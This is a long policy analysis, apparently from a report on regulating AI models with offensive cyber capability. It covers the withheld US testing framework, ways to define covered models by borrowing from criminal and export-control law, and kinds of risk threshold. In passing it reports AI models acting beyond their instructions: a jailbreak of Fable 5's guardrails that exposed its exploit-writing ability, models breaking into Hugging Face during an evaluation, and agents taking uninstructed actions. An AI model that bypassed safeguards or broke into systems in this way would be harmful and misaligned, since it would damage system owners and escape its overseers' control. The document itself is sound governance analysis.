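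Several groups have tried to get the framework's text, including a coalition from the left and the right that asked the White House in September to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that month that the administration had still not done so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

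The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they were almost entirely redacted. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

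The government's publications since October don't help a developer find out whether its model is covered. On October 16 three agencies, including the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In December the White House announced dates for carrying out its September accord with six technology companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

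CAISI's test reports might have given outsiders a rough guide. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Without them, outside researchers have no federal results to compare with the NSA's decisions. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

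### Voluntary, de facto licensing or too weak?

Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress call the system de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation post makes the same charge. When Trump signed the order, its author predicted that it would establish an involuntary approval regime, and later took the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that once the government had pulled Anthropic's models, its request to OpenAI carried an implied threat.

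The other side can point to clause 3(c) and to the lack of a penalty for staying out. OpenAI itself described a request, and nobody has shown what would have happened if it had refused. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release in July, and Forlini mentions no delay.

The public record shows that the government can delay a release and has done so, but not that every powerful model needs approval. The Fable 5 case resembled a product recall more than a refused licence, since the model was already public. Even so, a company planning a launch has to allow for a possible delay. Under formal licensing, it would at least know whom to ask and on what grounds it could be refused.

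Others find the system too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. In November, he told an audience that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job, according to MeriTalk.

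These complaints and the charge that the framework amounts to licensing can both be true. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse a request, while one that doesn't care about that goodwill can ignore the framework. A binding duty that gave the government limited powers would require the same of both.

### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order on narrower grounds, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outsider can catch it. A faulty test could exempt a dangerous model or cover a harmless one, and the developer would see only the result.

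The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do cleared work with the agencies, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending financially on AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost.

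This would answer Gottheimer's point about clearances. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose test they would check. Leaks suggest that the framework already spreads the review among several officials. That may reduce one director's influence, but it doesn't give the benchmark an outside check.

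### Five questions for the framework

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. She proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions. She includes customers because the Fable 5 shutdown affected organisations that had built on Anthropic's models and got no warning.

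| Question | Under the order | In practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A threshold on a classified test of cyber capability | Reportedly, closed-source models with undefined "state-of-the-art" capabilities |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners; no rule for what follows | GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its partners |
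| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Partners chosen by government and developer together; no criteria | Roughly 100 organisations, according to De Mooy; criteria unpublished |
| What can a developer do about a wrong determination? | No appeal procedure and no enforceable rights | Fable 5 returned after Anthropic worked with officials on security |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish | Framework withheld and records heavily redacted |

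Her own answers would make the order more like an administrative procedure. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

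The government could disclose most of this without giving up much secrecy. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to exploit a flaw from the number and length of reviews. The exception may be a public notice that the government has restricted a particular model, which would alert foreign intelligence services to a model worth stealing. De Mooy would publish such notices anyway, and after Fable 5 it's hard to see how the government could hide the withdrawal of a widely used model.

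### Should the threshold be secret?

The government has good reasons to classify the test. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would stop measuring general ability. The tasks might also contain unpatched flaws or techniques that the NSA itself uses. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column otherwise sceptical of the secrecy, argues that the guidelines mainly give the government a head start on coming capabilities, and that the government would want to keep any strategic advantage in offensive cyber private.

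Those reasons apply to the tasks and the detailed results, but less strongly to the threshold. Publishing a sentence such as "the model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit without human help" wouldn't reveal which flaws the NSA uses. It might tell a foreign government roughly what worries American officials, but Anthropic and other developers already publish far more detailed accounts of what their models can do.

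When the threshold is secret, developers can't check for themselves whether the framework is likely to cover their models. Axios reports that companies want to know this early so they can plan. Large companies that attended the August meetings can ask the officials they met. A new company may not know whom to ask, and it can't argue that its model falls below a threshold it hasn't seen. In a voluntary system, it can at least stay out. If the law imposed fines and the threshold stayed secret, the government could punish companies for breaking a rule they couldn't read.

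De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison works only in part, because an engineer can read the key length off a design but usually has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict before the end of a training run whether their model will face review. Publishing a capability threshold can't guarantee this, because the ability may appear late in training or after it.

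A law could combine a public description with a classified test and adopt from clause 3(b)(i) the developer's right to ask whether a model is covered. Suppose a forty-person company has trained a model to write code. The law covers models that can build working exploits without human help, and it lists the kinds of evidence that should prompt a developer to request a determination. In-house tests show that the model can sometimes build such exploits, so the company files a request. The authority has 14 days to run its classified test and reply. It replies that the model is covered and names the ability that met the threshold, but withholds the test tasks. The company now knows its duties and can ask an assessor with security clearance to check the result.

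If the authority missed the deadline, the company could treat the model as not covered until it heard otherwise, without penalty for that period. This rule protects the company from an overworked agency, but it could also let a dangerous model through while the agency caught up. If the public description is too broad, developers of ordinary coding tools will flood the authority with requests. If it is too narrow, a developer may honestly conclude that it has no reason to ask, so the authority would need its own power to call a model in for testing.

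## Define the category: what separates offensive AI from general-purpose AI

A developer can judge whether a notification law might apply to its model only if the law defines the category in terms the developer can apply. The definition can depend on what the developer built the model for, what the model can do in a test, what the supplier sells it for, or what users can actually get from it. Since 2001, criminal law and export controls have used most of these approaches for ordinary hacking tools. Each time, it was hard to restrict the tools without also restricting defenders who need them.

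### Four sample clauses

A definition by purpose depends on the developer's aim.

> *Design clause:* A covered system is an AI model or system specially designed or modified to exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems or to carry out intrusions into them.

A developer knows its aim before training starts, so it can tell at that point whether this clause applies. An inspector can check the developer's stated aim against the training data and product plans.

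A definition by measured capability ignores the aim.

> *Capability clause:* A covered model is an AI model that, without human help and with its safeguards switched off, can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs an attacker's commands.

Whether a model is in the category can depend on which ability the drafter names. Kimi K3 could not run its own commands through any of the 41 test flaws, so it would probably fall outside the sample clause. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, so it would fall inside a clause that named a complete intrusion and required only one success.

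A definition by intended or marketed use depends on what the supplier tells its customers.

> Under the marketing clause, a covered system is an AI model or system that its supplier advertises, documents or sells for exploiting vulnerabilities or carrying out intrusions, with or without permission from the owners of the targeted systems.

The clause covers hacking "with or without" authorisation because a supplier who sells to criminals is unlikely to file a notice. If it covered only unauthorised hacking, it would apply to almost nobody who would comply.

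A definition by access depends on what people outside the company can do with the product on the day they get it.

> *Access clause:* A deployment is covered if anyone outside the developer can obtain working exploits or automated intrusions from an AI model with its safeguards in force.

This clause gives developers a reason to build good safeguards, since a model that reliably refuses to hack would need no notice.

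### Criminal law: tools and guilty minds

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, combines a design test with a test of intent. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to use it for such an offence. The treaty's drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could rarely prove this. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use. Article 6 doesn't impose liability for work such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Lack of criminal intent therefore protects a company that sells penetration-testing software, which imitates an attack to find weaknesses, even if the software looks exactly like a criminal's tool.

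Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", including a program or data, regardless of what it was designed to do. It is an offence to make or supply one intending it to be used for computer misuse, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The second offence worried security professionals, because anyone who publishes a popular tool can expect some misuse. Guidance for prosecutors addresses this concern by listing factors to consider, including whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels.

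A belief test would work badly for AI models. Since the 2025 espionage campaign, every developer of a capable coding model has had reason to believe that some users will attempt intrusions with it. That is true of weak models as well as strong ones, so the test wouldn't help an authority identify the dangerous ones.

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, in force since 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit data espionage or the interception of data. Security professionals feared it would criminalise their daily work, and several people, including the head of a security company and a computer science lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because the law, properly read, didn't put the complainants at risk of prosecution. The court explained that the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified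 it with the intention of committing these offences. That intention must also show outwardly, for instance in the program's form or in marketing plainly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the section, even if they are suitable for crime. A tester who obtains real malware to check a client's defences is also safe, because he doesn't intend to prepare a crime.

This reading protects defenders well, but it would make a notification law ineffective. Anthropic did not intend to commit computer crimes with Mythos Preview, and nothing in its marketing suggested otherwise. Criminal law requires a guilty mind because it determines who is punished, but a notification duty has to cover developers who mean no harm. A drafter can therefore borrow the protection for authorised testing from these laws, but not their test of intent.

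### Export control: the trouble with "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, tried to describe the technology instead. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the Arab Spring revealed repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its control list.

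Under the definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures. It must also either extract data or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The control applied to systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to technology for developing intrusion software, but not to the intrusion software itself.

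Privacy International defended this structure in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, arguing that the broad definition mattered less than critics thought because the control was aimed at the software on an operator's servers, not the malware that infects a device. A Just Security article doubted that the two can be separated. It questioned whether a security auditor's rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, really differs from the tool that installs and communicates with it.

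The dispute became urgent in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed adding the control to American law. The proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register, expressly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for anything with zero-day capabilities.

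Almost 300 comments arrived. *Information Security Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), the later rule from the department's export-control office, groups them into three complaints: the entries were too broad and described the targets inaccurately, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate transactions, and the control on development technology could cripple research. Hinck adds that vendors such as Symantec and FireEye objected to the definition because ordinary security products also "hook" into a system and modify its code.

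Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, found a deeper fault in the definition, which was supposed to describe a technical ability without reference to anyone's intentions. A program has no "standard" execution path apart from what its programmers intended, and in general nobody can infer those intentions from the code. Debuggers and every security patch also change execution paths. Bratus concluded that the wording in effect defined intrusion software as anything that makes a program do what its programmers didn't intend.

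A capability clause for AI could repeat this mistake if it covered any model that can make software "behave abnormally". The sample clause avoids most of the problem by naming a result that a tester can observe, which is whether the attacker's commands run on the test machine. The tester owns the machine and decides beforehand who counts as an attacker, so nobody needs to work out what a programmer intended.

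### The repairs of 2017 and 2021

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. They rejected narrower language in 2016 but agreed to three changes in December 2017. The control on software and hardware now applied to tools for generating, delivering or exercising "command and control" over intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it. Technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response was exempt, as was software that only provides updates authorised by a system's owner.

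SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reported that the wording was still broad and didn't adequately separate beneficial tools from malicious ones. Hinck also noted that legitimate tools might have uses other than disclosure and incident response.

The American rule of October 2021, in effect since March 2022, therefore added a licence exception. It allows exports without a licence to most destinations and treats banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies especially favourably. An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation.

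The department explained how the rule applies in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The rule does not control vulnerability scanners, because they find flaws without exploiting them. Nor does it control penetration-testing tools that weren't designed to avoid detection, though many commercial products are designed to do so. It controls the tools that launch or direct exploits and the know-how for developing exploits, but not the exploits themselves.

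One of the department's examples shows that the need for a licence can depend on the recipient. An American security specialist doesn't need a licence to train the incident-response staff of a company in a restricted country, but does need one if officials of that country's government join the class and the training would release controlled software or technology to them.

These changes saved the control, but they work because an exporter usually knows its customer. An AI service may have millions of users, and the developer has checked the identity of only a few, so the end-user approach suits a programme of vetted partners much better than a public chatbot.

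Two other features of the export rules would make them poor models for a notification law. First, the definition of intrusion software requires stealth or an ability to defeat protections. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a clause that required stealth might exempt a model that breaks into networks successfully but is easy to detect. Second, American export rules don't apply to published software, so a model whose weights anyone can download would probably be exempt even if its only purpose was to write exploits.

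### Europe's "cyber-surveillance items"

The EU's export regulation goes further than Wassenaar by covering "cyber-surveillance items", which are specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This definition fits spyware for a secret police but not a tool for shutting down a power grid. It also excludes most defenders' tools, since penetration-testing software generally has a different purpose.

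The regulation also has a catch-all for items that aren't on the control list but may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that it takes effect when an authority tells an exporter that it needs a licence, or when an exporter asks. They show that a list alone isn't enough, because companies have reportedly exported digital forensics tools that do similar work to listed items but need no licence because they don't meet the list's technical specifications.

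The same could happen with a capability clause that named one narrow test. A developer might build a model that breaks into networks with stolen passwords but writes poor exploits, and the model would fall just outside the sample clause. An authority with the power to call in such a model could still examine it, much as under the European catch-all.

The Pall Mall Process is a Franco-British initiative against the spread of commercial hacking tools. Its 2025 code of practice commits states to control "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" but leaves the term undefined. Officials involved in the process have indicated that they mainly mean spyware, hacking services, and vulnerabilities and exploits. An undefined term is tolerable in a voluntary code between governments, but a company facing a fine needs to know whether the law covers it.

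### Why a purpose test misses general models

Most of these laws use some version of "specially designed", which works reasonably well for specialised tools. Spyware has a control panel, a target list and functions for hiding itself. An investigator can infer its purpose from these features, as the German court suggested.

A general model gives an investigator much less evidence of offensive design. Its ability to hack may come from general gains in coding, as Mythos Preview's did. The design clause would exempt that model while covering a much weaker tool whose maker honestly described it as a penetration-testing agent. Developers would also learn to call their models coding assistants.

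The marketing clause has the same gap, and it is even easier to exploit because changing a brochure is easier than changing a model. The clause could also treat equally capable models differently. A developer that openly offered its model to security teams would have to notify, while a competitor could avoid the duty by keeping quiet about its model's capabilities.

Defenders of a purpose test can reply that developers leave evidence of their aims. If a company trains a general model on thousands of exploit-writing exercises, one could argue that it has modified the model for hacking, however it markets the model. The test would then cover some general models. But companies also use such exercises to teach a model to find and repair flaws, so people would still dispute the company's intent. The test would also not cover a model that learned to hack without these exercises.

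Marketing evidence would be more useful for helping an authority decide which unreported models to examine first, because it is public and easy to check.

### If every frontier model qualifies

Capability tests have the opposite problem. If hacking ability comes with general coding skill, every leading model may eventually meet the threshold, and "offensive AI" would then mean the same thing as "frontier AI". The authority would receive a notice for every major release and learn little from the classification.

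The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, finds that all its member companies treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The thresholds in their safety policies mostly concern two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out attacks from start to finish without human help. The report warns that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

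Many of the policies qualify these thresholds with words such as "significant" or "material". The Forum concedes that such words leave developers to judge how much help is too much. A statute that copied them would let the companies it regulates decide which models the category covers. Meta's wording is more concrete, since it refers to the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. But the Forum finds limited agreement on what best practice means, so a statute using Meta's wording would need to define that term.

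The best reply to the objection is that a large category can still be useful. A fire code applies to every restaurant kitchen because every kitchen is a fire risk. If all frontier models can break into networks, security agencies need to hear about all of them, and notification burdens developers far less than licensing. The two categories also differ in some cases. A small model trained only on exploits could pass the test without being a frontier model, while Kimi K3, a strong general model, would probably have failed the sample clause in July.

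This reply holds only as long as the duty stays light. If the law delayed models in the category by three months, a test that nearly every new model met would slow AI releases in general. A legislature might want that, but it should then debate it openly rather than introduce it through a definition of hacking.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model or two?

A capability clause still has to state whether the authority tests the weights, the model with its safeguards, or the whole system including its harness. Anthropic's June 2026 release is a good test case because the public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards.

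A law that classified weights would treat Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one covered model, while a law that classified models together with their safeguards would cover only Mythos 5, provided Fable 5's safeguards worked. The second approach may seem fairer, since ordinary users weren't supposed to be able to get exploits from Fable 5.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the government reportedly acted that month after someone discovered a way around Fable 5's guardrails, which exposed the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Under a definition that depended on safeguards, Fable 5 would have entered the category only when the bypass was discovered. The model was already public by then, so a duty to notify before deployment would have started too late.

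Classifying the whole system might also require a new determination for each combination of components, because developers constantly change their harnesses and filters, and thousands of businesses build their own products on the same model. A definition limited to what users can access would miss purely internal use, such as the evaluation from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

A drafter should therefore classify the model itself, based on tests with its safeguards off. Executive Order 14110 took this approach by ignoring safeguards in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Defining a model by its weights alone would be too narrow, because refusal training changes the weights, and a developer could claim that a version with extra refusal training was a new model. The law can prevent this by treating versions that differ only in their safeguards as one model.

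Developers with the same classification can have different duties. The model's ability can determine whether a developer must notify, and the access the developer offers can determine how much the notice must contain or how early it is due. This addresses the objection that classifying a company that spends heavily on safeguards the same as one that spends nothing is unfair to careful developers.

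The government first restricted both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 based on what the model could do, then set different terms for each form of access, without publishing its criteria. Two weeks after imposing the restrictions, it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. International access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with tighter guardrails.

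The episode also shows that the law may need to say explicitly that it covers access to a hosted model. Under the 2022 guidance, running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States was not an export. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who regard the June measure as the first export control enforced against access to a running model. A statute that covered only the "transfer" or "supply" of a model could revive the argument that hosted access falls outside the law.

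### Exemptions for defensive use

The definition should not exempt models built or released for defence. Such an exemption would have applied to Project Glasswing and so excluded Mythos Preview from the category. Attackers can also claim a defensive purpose, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did.

The older laws suggest exempting activities instead. The Budapest Convention protects authorised testing, and the 2017 Wassenaar changes protect disclosure and incident response. A notification law could say:

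> A person who only uses a covered model need not give notice. Nothing in this Act restricts testing a system with its owner's permission, reporting a vulnerability, sharing an exploit to fix or study a flaw, or responding to an incident.

The words "or study" go further than the American export rule, which exempts disclosure only to a recipient responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair. That rule doesn't cover sharing for general research. An independent researcher may not qualify, even though exploit code is often the quickest way to explain a problem to a colleague.

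Someone could abuse the exemption by calling a criminal operation a test, but the clause only removes a reporting duty. It gives nobody access to a model, and unauthorised intrusion would still be punishable under other laws. The American licence exception needs stronger safeguards against false claims because it allows the tools themselves to be exported.

### Five products under the four clauses

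Suppose an authority has to classify five products:

- A conventional vulnerability scanner compares a company's software with a list of known flaws and prints a report.
- A start-up sells a penetration-testing agent, which it built on another company's frontier model. The agent breaks into clients' networks with their permission.
- The developer of that frontier model sells it as a general assistant. A few business customers get it without cyber refusals, and the model passes the test in the capability clause.
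- The public gets the same model behind refusals that work.
- A hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model to write exploits and posts it online without a description. It also passes the test.

| Product | Design clause | Capability clause | Marketing clause | Access clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional vulnerability scanner | No | No | No | No |
| Penetration-testing agent | Yes | Only through the underlying model | Yes | Yes |
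| General frontier model without refusals | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same model behind refusals | No | Yes | No | No, while the refusals hold |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All four clauses, like the American export rule, exclude the scanner because it doesn't exploit what it finds. They give different results for every other system. The design and marketing clauses cover the start-up's agent but not the frontier model that gives the agent its ability. The marketing clause also doesn't cover the hobbyist's model, because he wrote nothing about it. The design clause covers his model in principle, but the authority would have to prove what he fine-tuned it for.

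The capability clause covers the frontier model in both forms and the hobbyist's model. It has a gap at the penetration-testing agent. If the start-up had built a very good harness around a weaker model, the agent might pass a test that the model alone would fail. The drafter can close most of that gap by borrowing from the design clause:

> A covered model is an AI model that can, without human help and with its safeguards switched off, turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs an attacker's commands. Versions that differ only in their safeguards count as one model. A system specially designed to carry out intrusions counts as a covered model if the whole system has this ability but the model inside it does not.

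Under this combined clause, the start-up would not have to give notice for an agent built on a frontier model that is already covered, since that model's developer has the duty. It would have to give notice if its own harness raised a model above the capability threshold. A simple penetration-testing script would not be covered because it can only run exploits that people have already written. The clause would still miss a general coding harness that accidentally raised a weaker model above the threshold, because nobody designed that system for intrusions.

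## Choose the kind of threshold

A law can use one criterion to define the models it covers and another to trigger the developer's duty. Executive Order 14110, for example, combined a definition based on cyber capability with a trigger based on compute. A drafter who defines covered models by their ability to build exploits still has to choose the event that obliges a developer to act.

| Trigger | What someone measures | When the answer comes | Who can check it | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
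|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculation used in training | Before training starts | An auditor with the developer's or cloud provider's records | A huge model that programs badly | A small model trained heavily on code |
| Developer size | Revenue, staff or spending | With each year's accounts | Any auditor | A large company's weak model | A start-up's strong model |
| Absolute capability | What the model can do in a test | Late in training or afterwards | Anyone with the model, the test and the skill to run it | A model that beats the test network but not a well-defended one | A model whose testers failed to draw out its best performance |
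| Uplift | How much better a defined attacker does with the model | After a trial with people | Evaluators who can recruit similar people | A trial that denies the comparison group tools real attackers have | Help for experts, if the trial used only novices |
| Expected harm | Estimated damage per year | After capability tests, as an estimate | Anyone can redo the sums, but few can check the inputs | A model that helps with phishing but can't break into a network | A kind of attack that the analysts left out |
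| Designation | Whatever the authority considers relevant | When the authority decides | A court or other reviewer, if the authority gives reasons | A model that alarms officials on thin evidence | A model the authority hasn't heard of |

The triggers that a developer can apply early are poor guides to hacking ability, and the better guides give their answer late.

### Compute and company size

For a notification law, the main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can give notice before training starts, as the EU's rules sometimes require. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute thresholds the most straightforward to measure, but warns that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A fixed figure also becomes outdated, because developers need less compute for the same ability as training methods improve, and a better harness can make a model better at hacking without further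 training.

Company size is even easier to check, but it has almost nothing to do with a model's ability to hack. A start-up can train a strong model on investors' money before it has any sales, and it would then escape the heavier duties under California's $500 million revenue line. Size is more useful for deciding how much work the law requires of a developer. For example, the authority could run the expensive test itself for companies below a certain revenue instead of exempting them.

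### How developers word their cyber thresholds

The Forum finds that companies' cyber policies most often use capability thresholds, because these track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording used by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers more companies, including Amazon.

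| Developer | Level | Wording | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Absolute capability |
| OpenAI | Critical | Zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or novel end-to-end attacks from only a high-level goal | Absolute capability |
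| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and expected harm |
| Amazon | Critical | "material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Anthropic | None | An earlier policy described sophisticated, destructive attacks without fixing a threshold | None |

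OpenAI's two levels come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company was still using the Critical wording in September 2026. Google's level comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). That version introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyber.

An uplift threshold can cover models that an absolute test of automation would miss. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level depends on "automating", although a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. To measure uplift, testers could give one group of computer science students the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group break into a test machine. Such a trial takes weeks, and its result depends on who takes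 part. Jackson and colleagues quote an unusually measurable uplift threshold from Magic, an AI coding company, whose policy tests whether the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Google's is a world without generative AI, while Amazon's is other public research and tools. Suppose someone releases an open-weight model next spring that hacks as well as Mythos Preview. Under Amazon's wording, an equally capable model released afterwards might provide no material uplift and so never cross the threshold, but under Google's it still could. At a later step, however, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

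A notification law should measure risk against a fixed baseline, because the authority needs to hear about the second dangerous model as well as the first. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure risk against their competitors. They scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

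According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described serious cyber abilities but left the threshold to be set later, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic compliance framework has risk tiers for cyber offence but doesn't explicitly link them to thresholds.

Two releases in April 2026 show the difference this made. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs of The Last Ones, a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and opened a programme of vetted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, but no cyber threshold in the company's scaling policy applied to it. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, through Project Glasswing, so the missing threshold didn't lead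 to a looser release, but it left outsiders with no rule to hold the company to next time.

### How OpenAI applied "Critical" to Astra

Well before OpenAI classified any model as High, it expected its models to reach that level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though every new model could reach it. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a staged hacking contest, in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

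On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. It had expert opinions and a few days of internal test results. Without waiting for a firm finding, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence". OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

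Benchmarks alone didn't settle the matter. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen test material during training. It therefore built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts also tested it against a browser and an operating system hardened with extra protections. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

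This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't fully match the wording of the threshold. The Critical threshold requires exploits of "all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI describes successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. But if a statute used this wording, a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could argue for months about how many systems count as "many".

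If a duty to notify had begun when OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the government would have received notice two days before release, compared with almost four weeks if the duty had begun when OpenAI could no longer rule this out. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies on testing, so officials probably didn't have to wait until September, but another company might not volunteer.

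Astra also shows how quickly a distant threshold can become relevant. The commentary on OpenAI's framework described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high". A model reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published the wording.

### Expected harm: attempts, successes and damage

Capability thresholds don't explain why the line belongs at one ability rather than another. An estimate of expected harm can. Anterola and colleagues start from three numbers for each kind of attack: the attempts per year (*N*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the average harm from a success (*h*). They compare the product with AI to the product without it, then multiply the difference by an exposure factor (*s*) that depends on how the developer releases the model:

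> Added annual harm = *s* × (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI), summed over all kinds of attack

Ransomware against large companies illustrates the calculation. The assumed baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed. Each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. In the scenario, anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public programming interface (API), and attackers make 5,000 more attempts, an increase of 10 per cent. Sixty per cent of these succeed, a rate taken from the model's six completions in ten runs. The 3,000 extra successes cost $12 billion.

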